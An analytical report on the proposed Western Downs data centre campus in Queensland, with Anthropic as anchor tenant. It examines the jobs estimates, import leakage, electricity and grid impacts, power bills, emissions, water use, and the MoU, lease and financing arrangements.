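Urbis estimates that construction would create about 1,500 direct jobs and 2,120 indirect ones, which are jobs at suppliers and at the businesses where workers spend their wages. The finished campus would have about 1,400 jobs on site and support another 2,100 elsewhere. Economists calculate indirect jobs with a model, which can overstate them if the people who fill them would otherwise have worked somewhere else. Urbis also expects the campus to add about A$760 million a year to Queensland's economy in gross value added, the value of what businesses produce minus the cost of what they buy to produce it.

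The village could house all 1,500 direct construction workers, so the developer is evidently prepared for most of them to come from outside the district. The village itself also drew objections.

The 1,400 permanent jobs are hard to reconcile with the developer's own traffic forecast. The transport assessment forecasts 86 light-vehicle, four bus and 30 heavy-vehicle movements a day once the campus is complete. Traffic engineers normally count an arrival and a departure as two movements, so this means 43 cars and two buses. With one person in each car and 50 on each bus, 143 people would arrive each day. If every movement were instead a round trip, the number would be 286. Shift work explains part of the difference, since not everyone works every day, but 1,400 is about five times the higher number.

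The number of jobs expected at the campus is not unusual for its cost, though. The New South Wales government expects 265 permanent jobs at Marsden Park, or about 85 per billion dollars, compared with about 97 per billion dollars of construction cost in the Western Downs. Either the traffic forecast is too low or the jobs estimate is too high. The council has reason to ask which, because road conditions depend on the traffic forecast and much of the public case for the campus depends on the jobs estimate.

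In a study for the industry association Data Centres Australia, Mandala Partners estimated that national capacity could reach 3.9 GW by 2030, with A$5.6 billion in annual economic activity and 23,040 ongoing jobs, or about 5.9 jobs per MW. Urbis's figures for the Western Downs, including indirect jobs, come to only 2.4 jobs per MW. The two studies measure different things, since Urbis looked at Queensland and Mandala at the whole country, but the gap is a reason not to apply the national ratio to this campus. Mandala's capacity figure is also higher than the 3.2 GW that the same association published with DC Byte. At 3.2 GW, Mandala's ratio would give about 18,900 jobs.

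Mandala also set out a scenario in which a further 1.9–2.9 GW of capacity could serve AI customers abroad, worth up to A$4.1 billion a year. The scenario depends on energy, workers, planning and investment, and Mandala cautioned that the opportunity was not guaranteed.

### How much of the money would stay in Australia

Toohey based his import estimate on the parts of a typical AI data centre. Servers and chips make up around 70% of the cost, and Australia imports effectively all of them. For his total to exceed 80%, at least a third of the remaining cost must also go on imports, such as electrical and cooling equipment. W.Media points out that he combined several sources and had no single Australian benchmark. The total is therefore approximate, but most of the money would still go overseas unless his share for servers and chips is far too high.

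HSBC reached a similar view from national statistics. Its chief economist for Australia, Paul Bloxham, found that imports offset nearly 85% of data centre investment's contribution to GDP growth, according to Financial Newswire's *Data centres ‘barely boosting’ Australia’s growth*. His measure differs from Toohey's, so the two percentages are close partly by chance, but both depend on the same imported equipment.

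BCG is much more hopeful, estimating that 2.5 GW of capacity could generate $100 billion or more in "locally retained economic impact" between 2026 and 2030. By Allens' figures, building 2.5 GW would cost A$37.5–50 billion, so BCG must be counting a great deal besides construction.

Toohey also argues in *Australia’s Data Centre Boom (the Counterview)* that most of the profit will go to foreign owners while Australians bear the side effects, as he believes happened with the country's liquefied natural gas exports. The campus only partly fits that description. Zerra DC is Singaporean and Anthropic is American, but Macquarie and Dexus are Australian, and their share of any profit would depend on terms the partners have not made public.

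Toohey's 80% is a share of a total that includes the computers, so it does not apply to the A$14.5 billion construction cost alone. On his proportions, at least A$4.8 billion of the construction cost would go on imports and up to A$9.7 billion would stay in Australia, spread over four to six years. Much of the money that stayed could go to engineers and contractors in Brisbane or further away rather than to businesses in the Western Downs.

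## The electricity and water the campus would need

If the computers in all four buildings ran at their full load of 1.44 GW all year, they would use about 12.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the main grid, puts the consumption of all Australian data centres at about 5 TWh in 2025–26 and forecasts 34 TWh by 2035–36. The campus could therefore use about two and a half times as much electricity as the whole industry does now, and more than a third of what AEMO expects the industry to use in 2035–36.

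### Load factor and overhead

The figure of 12.6 TWh is only a rough estimate because it treats the computers as if they always run at full power, which makes it too high, and omits cooling and electrical losses, which makes it too low. Engineers correct for these errors with the load factor and power usage effectiveness (PUE). The load factor is the computers' average power draw divided by their maximum. PUE is the whole site's electricity use divided by that of its computers, so a PUE of 1.3 means an overhead of 30%. Yearly consumption is the IT load (the computers' maximum power draw) times 8,760 hours, times the load factor, times the PUE.

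| Load factor | PUE 1.1 | PUE 1.3 | PUE 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.9 TWh | 16.4 TWh | 18.9 TWh |
| 80% | 11.1 TWh | 13.1 TWh | 15.1 TWh |
| 60% | 8.3 TWh | 9.8 TWh | 11.4 TWh |
| 40% | 5.6 TWh | 6.6 TWh | 7.6 TWh |

Press accounts of the application give neither number for this campus. Australian data centres as a group run far below capacity. AEMO's figure of 5 TWh a year averages about 570 MW, or 36–38% of the 1.5–1.6 GW now operating. New data centres take years to fill, and operators keep some capacity spare.

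The Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC), a federal investment body, published modelling by the consultancy Baringa that supports a similar conclusion. *Getting the balance right* forecasts that data centres will have an "operational capacity" of 2.2–3.2 GW by 2035, while the CEFC's announcement of the same research, *Data centre boom to reshape Australia's energy future* (2025), gives 4.7–7.4 GW. The lower range seems to be average consumption, because over a year it comes to 19–28 TWh, which fits the report's forecast that data centres will use 8–11% of Australia's electricity. If so, Baringa expects a load factor of around 45%.

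A building leased to one AI company would probably run at a higher load than that. AI chips are expensive and lose value quickly, so a tenant has reason to keep them busy, though demand for inference rises and falls through the day. At a load factor of 60–80% and a PUE of 1.1–1.3, the finished campus would use roughly 8–13 TWh a year. The first building, the only one with a named tenant, would use a quarter of that.

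Estimates of the campus's share of Queensland's electricity fit this range or go slightly above it. Analysts quoted by Hannam (2026), in *Bowen test*, put it at up to a fifth of the state's grid, and the figure in the MacroBusiness headline is a quarter. Queensland uses roughly 60 TWh a year, so a fifth would be 12 TWh and a quarter 15 TWh. The campus would reach the higher share only if its computers ran near full capacity and cooling used a fair amount of additional electricity.

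### Where the figure of 3.24 GW comes from

*State tells council to pause decision on Western Downs Digital Park* (Howland, 2026) puts the campus's maximum power demand at 3.24 GW. That is more than twice its IT load, and cooling cannot explain the difference. The number almost certainly comes from the engineering report, which lists 3.24 gigavolt-amperes for a six-building design, exactly six times the 540 MVA rating of the first stage's substation, but WDDP has applied for only four buildings.

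The change of unit from megavolt-amperes (MVA) to megawatts (MW) exaggerates the figure a little further. Volt-amperes measure the voltage and current equipment has to carry, while watts measure the power it delivers. The ratio of watts to volt-amperes, called the power factor, is usually slightly below one for a large data centre. At a power factor of 0.95, a 540 MVA substation could deliver 513 MW.

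A substation's rating also includes a reserve. If a building drew 513 MW to run 360 MW of computers, its PUE at that moment would be above 1.4. A PUE of 1.3 on a hot afternoon would mean 468 MW per building and about 1.9 GW for all four. Queensland's record demand is a little over 11 GW, so even 1.9 GW would be a very large addition. But nobody has applied to build 3.24 GW, which would use 28 TWh if it ran all year, over four-fifths of AEMO's forecast for the entire country in 2035–36.

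### How the campus would get its power

Powerlink, the state-owned company that runs Queensland's high-voltage network, would connect the campus to the grid. Australia's largest electricity user is the Tomago aluminium smelter in New South Wales. The Climate Council (2026) reported in June that a planned 1.2 GW data centre at Mamre Road in Sydney would have 25% more capacity than the smelter. On that basis, the four Western Downs buildings would have about 50% more capacity than the smelter. They would need almost twice the roughly 750 MW that the nearby Kogan Creek coal station can produce.

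The line connecting the campus to the Braemar substation would be short, but the lines that supply Braemar also need enough spare capacity. If they don't have it, the campus could wait years for power, because major transmission projects take five to ten years from planning to operation, according to the trade publication Global Transmission Report (2026). It describes the mismatch between that timeline and the much faster growth of data centres as the main constraint on connecting them. Anthropic hopes to use the first building in 2027, which is realistic only if the existing network can supply it with little new work. None of the reports on the campus mentions a signed connection agreement.

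The campus is also competing for a grid connection. Climate Council's *Pollution Pipeline* (2026) counts 225 data centres in line to connect to the main grid, more than double the number a year earlier. Developers will not build all of them, but Powerlink and its counterparts in other states have to study applications before they know which ones are serious.

The campus would need to buy electricity as well as connect to the grid. Most data centres buy electricity through power purchase agreements, according to The Conversation's *Can Australia build one of the world’s largest data centres?*. These are long contracts with a generator at an agreed price. The power comes from the shared grid, so at night a data centre with a solar contract runs on whatever the grid is producing.

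AltEnergy's *Three data centre projects in three states with three differing power plans* describes one contract for steadier supply. In June, Firmus, the AI computing company behind Project Southgate, signed a 12-year agreement with the energy trader Gunvor for 600 MW of firm electricity. The deal includes support for a battery at Koolunga in South Australia that can deliver 200 MW for four hours, or 800 megawatt-hours. One Western Downs building at full IT load would use about 5,040 megawatt-hours in the 14 hours outside the solar day, so running it on stored power alone during those hours would take more than six such batteries. Wind, hydro or gas would have to supply much of that electricity. Reports on the Western Downs campus do not name an electricity supplier.

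The batteries in the developer's plans are for short interruptions. Such batteries usually take over within a fraction of a second when the grid voltage dips, which protects the computers but can cause problems for other grid users. If a power line fault made all four buildings switch to their batteries at once, the grid would suddenly lose well over a gigawatt of demand and its frequency would jump. Grid operators therefore want large data centres to stay connected through brief faults.

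### On-site gas

Zerra DC has not ruled out building its own gas-fired power station at the campus, Howland reports. This would let the developer avoid some of the wait for new transmission lines. The power station would presumably need further planning permission, since WDDP's application covers the data centres, the workers' village and the concrete plant.

Generating the whole campus's 12.6 TWh a year from gas would take around 90 petajoules of fuel, because an efficient plant turns about half the energy in gas into electricity. Eastern Australia's homes, factories and power stations together use roughly 500 petajoules of gas a year. The plant would emit about 4.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, not counting methane that leaks from wells and pipelines.

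The Climate Council and its partner, the Carbon Zero Initiative, warn that data centre developers could outbid manufacturers for gas (Smith, 2026, *Report warns Hunter data centre proposals could add millions of tonnes*). This concern seems reasonable if several developers choose gas. A smaller plant that ran only during shortages would use far less gas and could count as firming under the federal proposal. The developer has not given a size for a gas plant, so it is impossible to say whether it has this kind or a larger one in mind.

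### How the campus could change other customers' bills

In the main grid's wholesale market, generators offer power at different prices, and AEMO accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand. The last offer it accepts sets the price every generator receives. A large new customer can therefore raise what everyone pays if it forces AEMO to use a more expensive power station.

In this simplified example, wind farms offer 3,000 MW in the evening at no charge, coal stations offer 4,000 MW at A$60 per megawatt-hour, and gas plants offer the rest at A$130. At midday, 8,000 MW of solar and wind is available.

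| Situation | Demand | Last generator needed | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, no campus | 6,500 MW | Coal | A$60 |
| Evening, with the campus | 7,940 MW | Gas | A$130 |
| Evening, with the campus and 1,440 MW of new wind or stored power | 7,940 MW | Coal | A$60 |
| Sunny midday, with the campus | 6,940 MW | Solar | A$0 |

In the second row, the other customers use no more electricity than before but pay A$455,000 more per hour. Retailers buy much of their power in advance at fixed prices, so the increase would reach household bills gradually. In the last row, the campus does no harm because it uses solar power that would otherwise go to waste. The CEFC report notes in the industry's favour that a steady load can use renewable output that the grid now cannot use. This benefit is limited to hours of surplus, and a data centre runs in the other hours too.

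Baringa also estimated that average wholesale prices would be 20% higher in 2035 if data centres bring no new renewables and storage, a figure the Climate Council cites. The Queenslander's *Dirty data* (2026) adds that the increase would be larger in New South Wales and Victoria, which suggests a smaller one in Queensland. Wholesale power makes up roughly a third of a typical household bill, so a 20% rise would add about 7% to the bill. The estimate covers the whole industry, and there is no published estimate for this campus alone.

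New coal power, which would count under the rules Queensland prefers, would also add supply. Edis (2026), in *The Queensland LNP plan for coal-powered data centres could cost taxpayers*, puts the cost at A$20 billion "a pop" and expects everyone's power prices to rise if data centres don't pay for new renewables and storage. According to the Grattan Institute, Australia would be building too little generation, storage and transmission even if the data centres went elsewhere, so a shortage in the 2030s would not be entirely due to them.

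Network charges can move bills in the opposite direction. Powerlink's costs are mostly fixed, and it recovers them from everyone who uses the network. For example, if the network cost A$1 billion a year and served 10,000 MW of demand, customers would pay A$100,000 per megawatt. A new 1,500 MW customer that needed no new shared lines would lower the charge to about A$87,000. If the customer needed upgrades costing A$200 million a year, the charge would rise to about A$104,000. In this example, other customers would gain as long as the upgrades cost less than A$150 million a year.

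The gain also depends on the customer staying. If Powerlink built new lines for four buildings and the developer finished only one, other customers could have to pay for the unused capacity. Lenders face a similar risk, but they can ask for a signed lease before lending.

### What the connection rules require

Under the National Electricity Rules, a large customer must already apply to the network owner, pay for the equipment that serves only that customer, and agree on technical standards, such as how its site behaves during a fault. AEMO checks the matters that affect the security of the whole system. However, the cost of upgrades deeper in the shared network can be added to the charges that all customers pay, if the upgrades pass a cost-benefit test.

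The current rules do not require a data centre to bring new electricity generation with it, and the federal proposal is meant to change that. Energy ministers agreed in July to develop rule changes that would treat data centres as "market participants", Argus Media reports. This would put duties directly on a data centre's owner, whereas most customers deal with the market only through a retailer.

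In New South Wales, the network company Transgrid has gone further and written a connection policy for data centres. *Supporting the backbone of the digital economy while protecting consumers* justifies the policy by the scale, pace and concentration of the projects around Sydney. The Western Downs has only one such project, but it is larger than any single Sydney site.

### The Climate Council's emissions estimate

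The Climate Council and the Carbon Zero Initiative published *Pollution Pipeline* on 19 November, eight days before Bleijie's direction. They estimated emissions in 2035 from nine large proposals, assuming developers build all of them and add no new renewables or storage to match their demand. The nine would use more than 50 TWh a year and emit 39.7 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. The Western Downs campus would account for 8.3 million tonnes, more than the Stanwell coal station in central Queensland emits.

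Howland reports that the Climate Council ranked the campus as the most polluting data centre proposal in the country. The report's totals by state are consistent with this but don't prove it:

| State or territory | Proposals | Emissions in 2035, million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 3 | 17.7 |
| New South Wales | 4 | 10.2 |
| Queensland | 1 (Western Downs) | 8.3 |
| Northern Territory | 1 | 3.5 (the remainder) |

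Smith gives 3.1 million tonnes for each of two proposals in the Hunter region of New South Wales, which leaves 4 million for the state's other two combined. Only a Victorian project could therefore exceed the Western Downs figure. The three Victorian projects average 5.9 million tonnes, so one could be higher if the other two were small.

The estimate of 8.3 million tonnes is plausible for a campus running on today's grid. Over 12.6 TWh, it comes to 0.66 tonnes per megawatt-hour, close to the current average in Queensland, where coal still supplies most of the electricity. The Conversation puts emissions from 1 GW of coal power at 6.3 million tonnes a year, which would be 9.1 million tonnes for 1.44 GW.

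The comparison with the Hunter is odd, though, because the two proposals there are for about 1 GW each. The Western Downs campus would have at most one and a half times the capacity of each but 2.7 times the emissions. The analysis may assume that Queensland will still burn much more coal than New South Wales in 2035, which is likely given the two governments' policies. It may also assume a bigger or more heavily used campus than the one in the application. At a load factor of 60% and a PUE of 1.1, the same 0.66 tonnes per megawatt-hour would give 5.5 million tonnes.

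The emissions estimate depends most on its assumption about renewables. If the federal law passes in the form Bowen described, the owner will have to match the campus's consumption with new renewable generation, and net emissions should be far lower. The estimate therefore shows what could happen without that law, or with a weak version of it. The Climate Council wants the rules to cover every data centre above 30 MW that starts operating after March 2026, with the matching supply built within three years. That would include the first Western Downs building even if it opened before the law took effect.

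Neither Howland nor The Queenslander reports a reply from Zerra DC, but the industry has responded to a similar report by Greenpeace. Belinda Dennett, head of Data Centres Australia, said the report "mischaracterises both the scale and the causal relationship" between data centres and emissions, according to Information Age's *Energy vampires*. Dennett argued that the same reasoning would also count against electric cars and electric heating, which add to demand on the grid too, and that moving computers back into office basements would be 67% less energy efficient.

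Dennett is right that any new load on a coal-heavy grid raises emissions at first. But electric cars replace petrol and electric heating often replaces gas, which offsets part of their emissions. The point about basements is sound for ordinary business computing but has little bearing on this campus, because nobody would run 1.44 GW of AI inference in office basements without it. Chris Briggs, an energy researcher at the Institute for Sustainable Futures, told AAP in a report carried by The Queenslander that data centres could reverse the clean-up of the power system or, done right, "actually help accelerate it".

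### How air cooling saves water

Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, which carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat per litre. To remove 1.44 GW of heat this way, the campus would have to evaporate about 600 litres a second, or 52 million litres a day, which is more water than Kogan has to spare. The Conversation gives a similar figure for a very large data centre, up to 40 million litres a day.

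Zerra DC plans to cool the campus with closed-loop systems, in which the same liquid circulates through pipes, picks up heat from the computers and releases it to the outside air through something like a car radiator. The term "100% air-cooled" in the developer's material refers to this last step, and the pipes would still hold a large amount of water.

Air cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. Evaporation can cool a liquid below the temperature of the surrounding air, especially in a dry climate, but a radiator cannot. When the air is too warm to cool the computers, the site has to run compressors like those in a refrigerator, and these use the most power on the summer afternoons when the grid is also under strain. Some newer AI servers accept coolant warmer than 40°C. If the tenant chose chips that allow this, the campus could leave the compressors off for most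 of the year.

The size of this penalty at Kogan is not public. Each 0.1 added to the PUE would add 144 MW to demand at full load, or 1.26 TWh a year. If coal stations with evaporative cooling supplied that extra electricity, they would use about 2.5 billion litres of water, at about two litres per kilowatt-hour. Evaporative cooling at the campus would use up to 19 billion litres, so air cooling would still save a great deal of water overall.

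### How much water the application asks for

The application gives a daily water need of 16.5 kilolitres (16,500 litres) after construction. Real Estate Source, citing the infrastructure assessment, reports this as the need of each building, while Craze reports it as the need of the whole centre. Accounts differ in the same way on the 26.9 megalitres (26.9 million litres) needed to flush and fill the cooling system at the start.

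| Use | If the figures are for the whole campus | If they are for each of four buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Daily operation | 16.5 kilolitres | 66 kilolitres |
| Yearly operation | 6 megalitres | 24 megalitres |
| First flush and fill | 26.9 megalitres | 107.6 megalitres |

Real Estate Source is more specific about where the number comes from, so the right-hand column is safer to use. Either way, the daily amount is about what the staff would need for toilets, kitchens and cleaning, which fits a design that evaporates no water for cooling. Even 66 kilolitres is less than a seven-hundredth of what evaporative cooling could use.

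Craze reports that rainwater would be the preferred source during operation, supplemented by recycled water and an existing dam on the property. The volumes look feasible. A roof of 36,000 square metres, the floor area of one building, would collect about 21 megalitres in a year with 600 millimetres of rain, which is typical for the Dalby area. The building would need 6 megalitres. If it had two storeys, the roof would be half that size and would still collect enough in an average year, though a long drought could empty the tanks. The first fill would be harder because it takes 26.9 megalitres, more than the larger roof would collect in a year.

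The Queenslander's *Boom or bust?* (2026) reports that farmers near the site fear for their water as well as their power. The campus's water use in operation gives them little cause for concern, but construction would use much more. Craze puts construction use at about 522 kilolitres a day, probably for the village of 1,500 workers, the concrete plant and dust control. If that rate held all year, construction would use 190 megalitres, eight times what four finished buildings would use in a year. Construction would last four to six years. Craze does not name a source for the water, and there is no town main near the site.

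## How Anthropic became the anchor tenant, April to September 2026

Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the federal government on 1 April 2026, nine days after the government published its expectations for data centres. On 16 September the company signed a lease for the first building of the Western Downs campus. Unlike the memorandum, the lease has legal force, but it still had unmet conditions in late November.

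### The memorandum of understanding

Tim Ayres, the federal industry and science minister, signed for the government, and chief executive Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic. It was the first agreement of its kind under the federal government's National AI Plan. Officials had listed the government's aims in a briefing for ministers, the Australian Government's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). The first was to "encourage Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia".

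Most of the text, which the Australian Government (2026) published the same day, concerns safety research, economic data, start-ups and skills. Three clauses bear on data centres:

- Anthropic recognises that Australia needs more energy supply and transmission, "with a focus on firmed renewables", and welcomes talks with the government on planning them.
- Anthropic supports the federal expectations and "will align its Australian operations" with them.
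- The two sides will forecast the infrastructure that advanced AI needs in Australia and the wider region.

Only the second clause contains a promise about conduct. None of the three specifies a site, a capacity, a sum of money or a date. The parties state that the memorandum "is not intended to have legal effect", so the government could not sue Anthropic for ignoring the expectations. They also state that it gives Anthropic no preference in federal procurement, grants or regulatory decisions.

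The promise is also harder to apply to a tenant than to a developer. At Kogan, Zerra DC would build the cooling system, arrange the grid connection and buy the electricity. Anthropic could keep its promise by writing the expectations into its lease, for example by requiring Zerra DC to buy renewable power. The lease terms that would show whether it did are not public.

Queensland was not a party to the memorandum. In the dispute that followed, Anthropic's support for firmed renewables put the company closer to Canberra's position than to Queensland's.

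Anthropic wrote in its statement that it was "exploring investments in data center infrastructure and energy throughout the country". The only sum it announced that day was A$3 million in Claude credits for four Australian research institutions. Ayres went further and said the two sides were "securing investment into Australia's energy grid", according to w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment* (2026), although neither had committed to any investment.

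### The search for capacity

Anthropic was looking for computing capacity in Australia before it signed the memorandum. In March it was considering existing data centres run by other companies, according to w.media's *Anthropic opens Sydney office as it explores AI infrastructure expansion*. *How exactly do data centres affect electricity prices?*, in the newsletter energyxai, points out that the company wrote of "compute capacity" and of early conversations about longer-term infrastructure. It interprets this to mean that Anthropic wanted the capacity for inference, and that large-scale training was a more distant prospect.

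A much larger figure came out later. Internal emails of the New South Wales government showed that Anthropic was interested in up to 5 GW of data centres in that state alone, according to the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney. That is about three times the capacity of all the data centres now operating in Australia. At full load, 5 GW of data centres would use about 44 TWh a year, more than the 34 TWh that the market operator expects all Australian data centres to use in 2035–36. The 5 GW figure is therefore best read as the upper limit of what was discussed in early talks, not as a building plan.

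Olivia Shen, the centre's director of strategic technologies, thought Australia attracted American AI companies because it has land, renewable energy and a stable democracy. She also mentioned uncertainty about regulation in the United States and "a lot of local opposition to data centres" there, which gave Anthropic a reason to spread its computing across countries. The Queensland site that Anthropic then chose also drew objections from hundreds of people.

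In early July the Australian Financial Review (AFR) reported on confidential tender documents in which Anthropic sought a long-term partner to build a campus of more than 1.4 GW, with at least 1 GW running by the end of 2027. According to w.media's summary of the AFR report, *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026), Anthropic had sent requests for proposals to several developers, including CDC Data Centres, AirTrunk, NEXTDC, IREN and Stack Infrastructure. It asked them about land, energy, security, experience and finance, and held site meetings in Canberra with shortlisted developers. It expected to decide within weeks and might divide the work among several companies.

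Anthropic declined to comment to the AFR. It had publicly confirmed that it was exploring data centre investments in Australia, and it was advertising data centre engineering jobs there. It had not confirmed the tender or the 1.4 GW or 5 GW figures.

The tender documents also put the debt and equity for such a project at US$12–15 billion, or about A$17.3–21.6 billion at the exchange rate Anthropic used in April. *Anthropic's $21.6b Aussie grab* (Switzer, 2026) presumably takes the figure in its headline from the top of that range. Even the bottom is well above the A$14.5 billion that the Western Downs applicant gives for building a campus of almost the same size. Either the campus is unusually cheap to build or the A$14.5 billion is too low, as Allens' construction costs also suggest.

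The AFR did not name Zerra DC, but its list of companies was incomplete. The Western Downs campus is close to the size Anthropic reportedly wanted, and the developer lodged its application about six weeks after the AFR's report. These facts suggest that Zerra DC designed the campus with the tender in mind, or at least offered it to Anthropic in response to it, though no public document confirms either.

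### What Anthropic signed in September

Crisafulli announced the deal in parliament on 16 September, calling it "an historic agreement" and saying it would add energy to the grid. Dunya News noted that Reuters could not immediately reach Anthropic for comment. Dexus told its investors about the project the same day in a market notice, *Australian Data Centres* (2026).

Sean, drawing on Dexus's disclosure, writes that Anthropic signed "lease papers" for stage one. The lease is probably for 360 MW, the planned IT load of the first building, though a tenant can rent part of a building. Kanchwala, relaying Reuters, writes that the lease "covers a data centre campus" with a planned capacity of 2.16 GW. ServerNews' *Anthropic заключила первое соглашение об аренде ИИ ЦОД в Австралии* (2026), a Russian report on the same story, says Anthropic is renting the whole campus. Sean's version is more convincing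 because it comes from one of the companies in the deal, and listed companies face penalties for misleading investors.

The first building's 360 MW alone would be a very large lease by Australian standards. Allens describes CDC Data Centres' 555 MW contract as the largest in the country's history, up from a previous record of 250 MW. But 360 MW is only 36% of the 1 GW that Anthropic reportedly wanted by the end of 2027, so the company would need other Australian sites to reach that target even if the Western Downs building opened on time.

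The length of the lease and the rent are not public. In The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026), AAP called it Anthropic's first "long-term lease" in Australia. The deal still needed clearance from the Foreign Investment Review Board, according to 李's *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, though strictly the board advises and the federal treasurer decides. Australian law generally treats a foreign company's lease as an interest in land if it is likely to last more than five years, so the need for clearance fits a lease of at least that length.

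Press reports name only one condition, foreign investment clearance. Planning permission is almost certainly another. Deals like this also commonly require a grid connection by a certain date and proof that the developer has raised the money.

The AAP report also says Zerra DC "forked out about $30 billion" for the campus, but that is the approximate value of the finished project, and construction has not begun.

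### The companies on the landlord's side

Zerra DC leads the development. According to Kanchwala, it is expected to buy renewable power under long contracts and to pay for its own grid connection. Howland later reported that the company has not ruled out a gas plant. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kanchwala's account, because a gas plant could serve as backup, but it makes the promise of renewable power less firm.

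Australian Data Centres runs two sites in Canberra, neither larger than 10 MW, according to New Project Media's *Dexus-backed data centre platform seeks capital partners*. One is a 7 MW centre for government and business customers, and the other is a 2009 building that it bought from the American telecoms company Verizon. The largest projects it had in development or planning were 200 MW each. The first Western Downs building would have at least 36 times the capacity of either Canberra site.

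New Project Media's sources said that Dexus owns a majority of Australian Data Centres and had been looking for outside investors in the company's projects. Dexus therefore probably does not intend to pay for its part of a multibillion-dollar campus alone, and a signed lease with Anthropic would make it easier to find investors.

Macquarie Capital is the part of the Macquarie group that advises on deals and invests the group's own money. The three partners have not published how they would divide ownership or costs.

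### What the tenant pays and what lenders rely on

In a typical large data centre lease, the landlord provides the building, the power equipment and the cooling, and the tenant brings its own computers. The tenant pays rent for each kilowatt of capacity it reserves, whether or not it uses that capacity, and pays separately for the electricity it consumes. The landlord can therefore predict its income without knowing how much the tenant will use its computers or what power will cost.

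A bank lends against that income. In the following example, a 360 MW building costs A$3.6 billion, a quarter of the A$14.5 billion construction cost. The rent after running expenses is A$360 million a year. The bank charges 7% interest and requires full repayment by the end of the lease, with rent at least 1.3 times the yearly repayments. These terms are illustrative, not those of the Western Downs deal.

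| Lease in place before construction | Largest loan | Money the owners must find |
|---|---|---|
| No lease | None | A$3.6bn |
| Half the building for 15 years | A$1.3bn | A$2.3bn |
| Whole building for 15 years | A$2.5bn | A$1.1bn |
| Whole building for 10 years | A$1.9bn | A$1.7bn |
| Whole building for 15 years, but a tenant with weaker credit | A$1.9bn | A$1.7bn |

In the last row, the bank protects itself in case the tenant fails by charging 9% interest and requiring rent of 1.5 times the repayments. This reduces the loan by about as much as shortening the lease by five years.

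The last row matters because Anthropic acknowledged in its tender documents that credit agencies rated it below investment grade, w.media reports. The agencies saw a higher risk that it would fail to pay its debts than they see in most large, established companies. Anthropic asked bidders to explain how they would raise the money despite the rating.

One answer is for a stronger company to promise to pay the rent if the tenant cannot. In June, the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed such support with Google, one of its investors, for data centre leases in the United States, according to Sydney Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Anthropic had by then signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements there, totalling over 1 GW. Other answers are a large deposit, a bank guarantee or more money from the owners. None of the reports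 on the Queensland lease mentions a guarantor, and the partners' choice among these options is not known.

### Who bears the loss if permission is late or refused

A condition in a lease usually comes with a deadline, often called a sunset date. If the landlord has not met the condition by then, one or both sides may leave without paying compensation. The usual division of losses is as follows, though a contract can change any of it:

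| Event | Landlord | Lenders | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council refuses permission | Loses its planning costs and any deposits on equipment | Lose little, because they seldom lend for construction before permission | Loses time and has to find capacity elsewhere |
| Permission comes late | Pays for staff, land and reserved equipment for longer | Wait | Waits, or leaves once the deadline passes |
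| Construction runs late | May owe the tenant compensation | Carry more risk on money already lent | May have computers with nowhere to run |
| The tenant stops paying after opening | Has to find a new tenant | Call on any guarantee, then on the building | Still owes the rent |

The campus falls between the first two rows. On the usual terms, most of the money at risk during the pause belongs to Zerra DC and its partners, but some may be Anthropic's. The AFR reported that Anthropic was willing to share development risk where a bidder had not yet secured a suitable site, which could mean paying part of the planning costs for a project that fails. That offer may not have applied at Kogan, because the landowner had consented to the application before Anthropic signed.

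The transformers are a likely source of loss. Large ones often take two years or more to arrive, so a developer that wants to open in 2027 has to order them before it has permission. If Zerra DC did so, it has probably paid deposits. These would retain some value after a refusal, because the company could use the equipment at another site or sell its place in the queue.

### Theseus Infrastructure

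On 10 August, five weeks before the Queensland lease, Anthropic announced a different arrangement with another part of the Macquarie group (Macquarie, 2026). A new company, Theseus Infrastructure, will develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Funds run by Macquarie Asset Management will own the company together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and the two owners will provide most of the equity for each project.

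Nothing published so far describes the Western Downs campus as a Theseus project. The two ventures are easy to confuse because Anthropic is the anchor tenant in both, and each has a Macquarie company behind it and a Singaporean partner. That partner is Zerra DC at Western Downs and GIC in Theseus. Theseus will begin with sites in the United States.

Theseus and Anthropic will look for sites together and design each data centre for Anthropic's use, whereas the Queensland developer had a site, a design and a planning application before the lease. The Queensland developer also needs other tenants for the remaining buildings unless Anthropic takes more space. Theseus has less of a problem with funding, because its owners have already agreed to supply most of the equity.

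Anthropic has also promised to cover any increase in consumer electricity prices caused by the Theseus sites. The known terms of the Queensland deal are narrower. Paying for a grid connection does not compensate households if the campus raises the wholesale price of power, although new renewable supply would reduce that effect. A similar promise for Queensland would answer one of the main objections to the campus.

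### How much a delay would matter to Anthropic

In the 11 months to mid-September, Anthropic signed agreements worth US$517 billion for 14.8 GW of computing capacity, according to ServerNews. The first Western Downs building would equal about 2.4% of that capacity, and all four buildings just under 10%. Headlines listed beside 李's article put a September agreement with the cloud company Lambda at US$35 billion and another with Rum Group at US$13.7 billion.

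The building may matter more in the short term than it appears to from these totals. Suppliers will deliver the 14.8 GW over several years, and some of it will be late. If only a few gigawatts arrive in 2027, 360 MW would be a noticeable part of that year's growth. Even so, Anthropic could probably cope with a delay of several months by sending work elsewhere.

The cost would rise sharply if Anthropic took delivery of the computers before the building was ready. Tim Toohey estimates that servers and chips make up 70% of the cost of an AI data centre. By that estimate, a A$3.6 billion building would hold about A$8.4 billion of computers. If they lost their value evenly over five years, each idle month would waste about A$140 million, compared with A$30 million in rent in the example above. Anthropic can avoid most of this loss by delaying its orders or installing the machines in another country,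 and it has had plenty of warning.

Anthropic can't easily replace capacity inside Australia with capacity abroad. Distance matters little for inference, but some customers want or need their data to stay in the country. Banks and government agencies are the most likely to ask for this, and w.media lists Commonwealth Bank among the Australian organisations Anthropic serves. Anthropic has not given this as its reason for the lease, but it would explain why the company wants a building for inference in Queensland when it has so much capacity elsewhere. In the meantime, Anthropic could rent space in existing Australian data centres, as it was considering in March, though probably not 360 MW at once.

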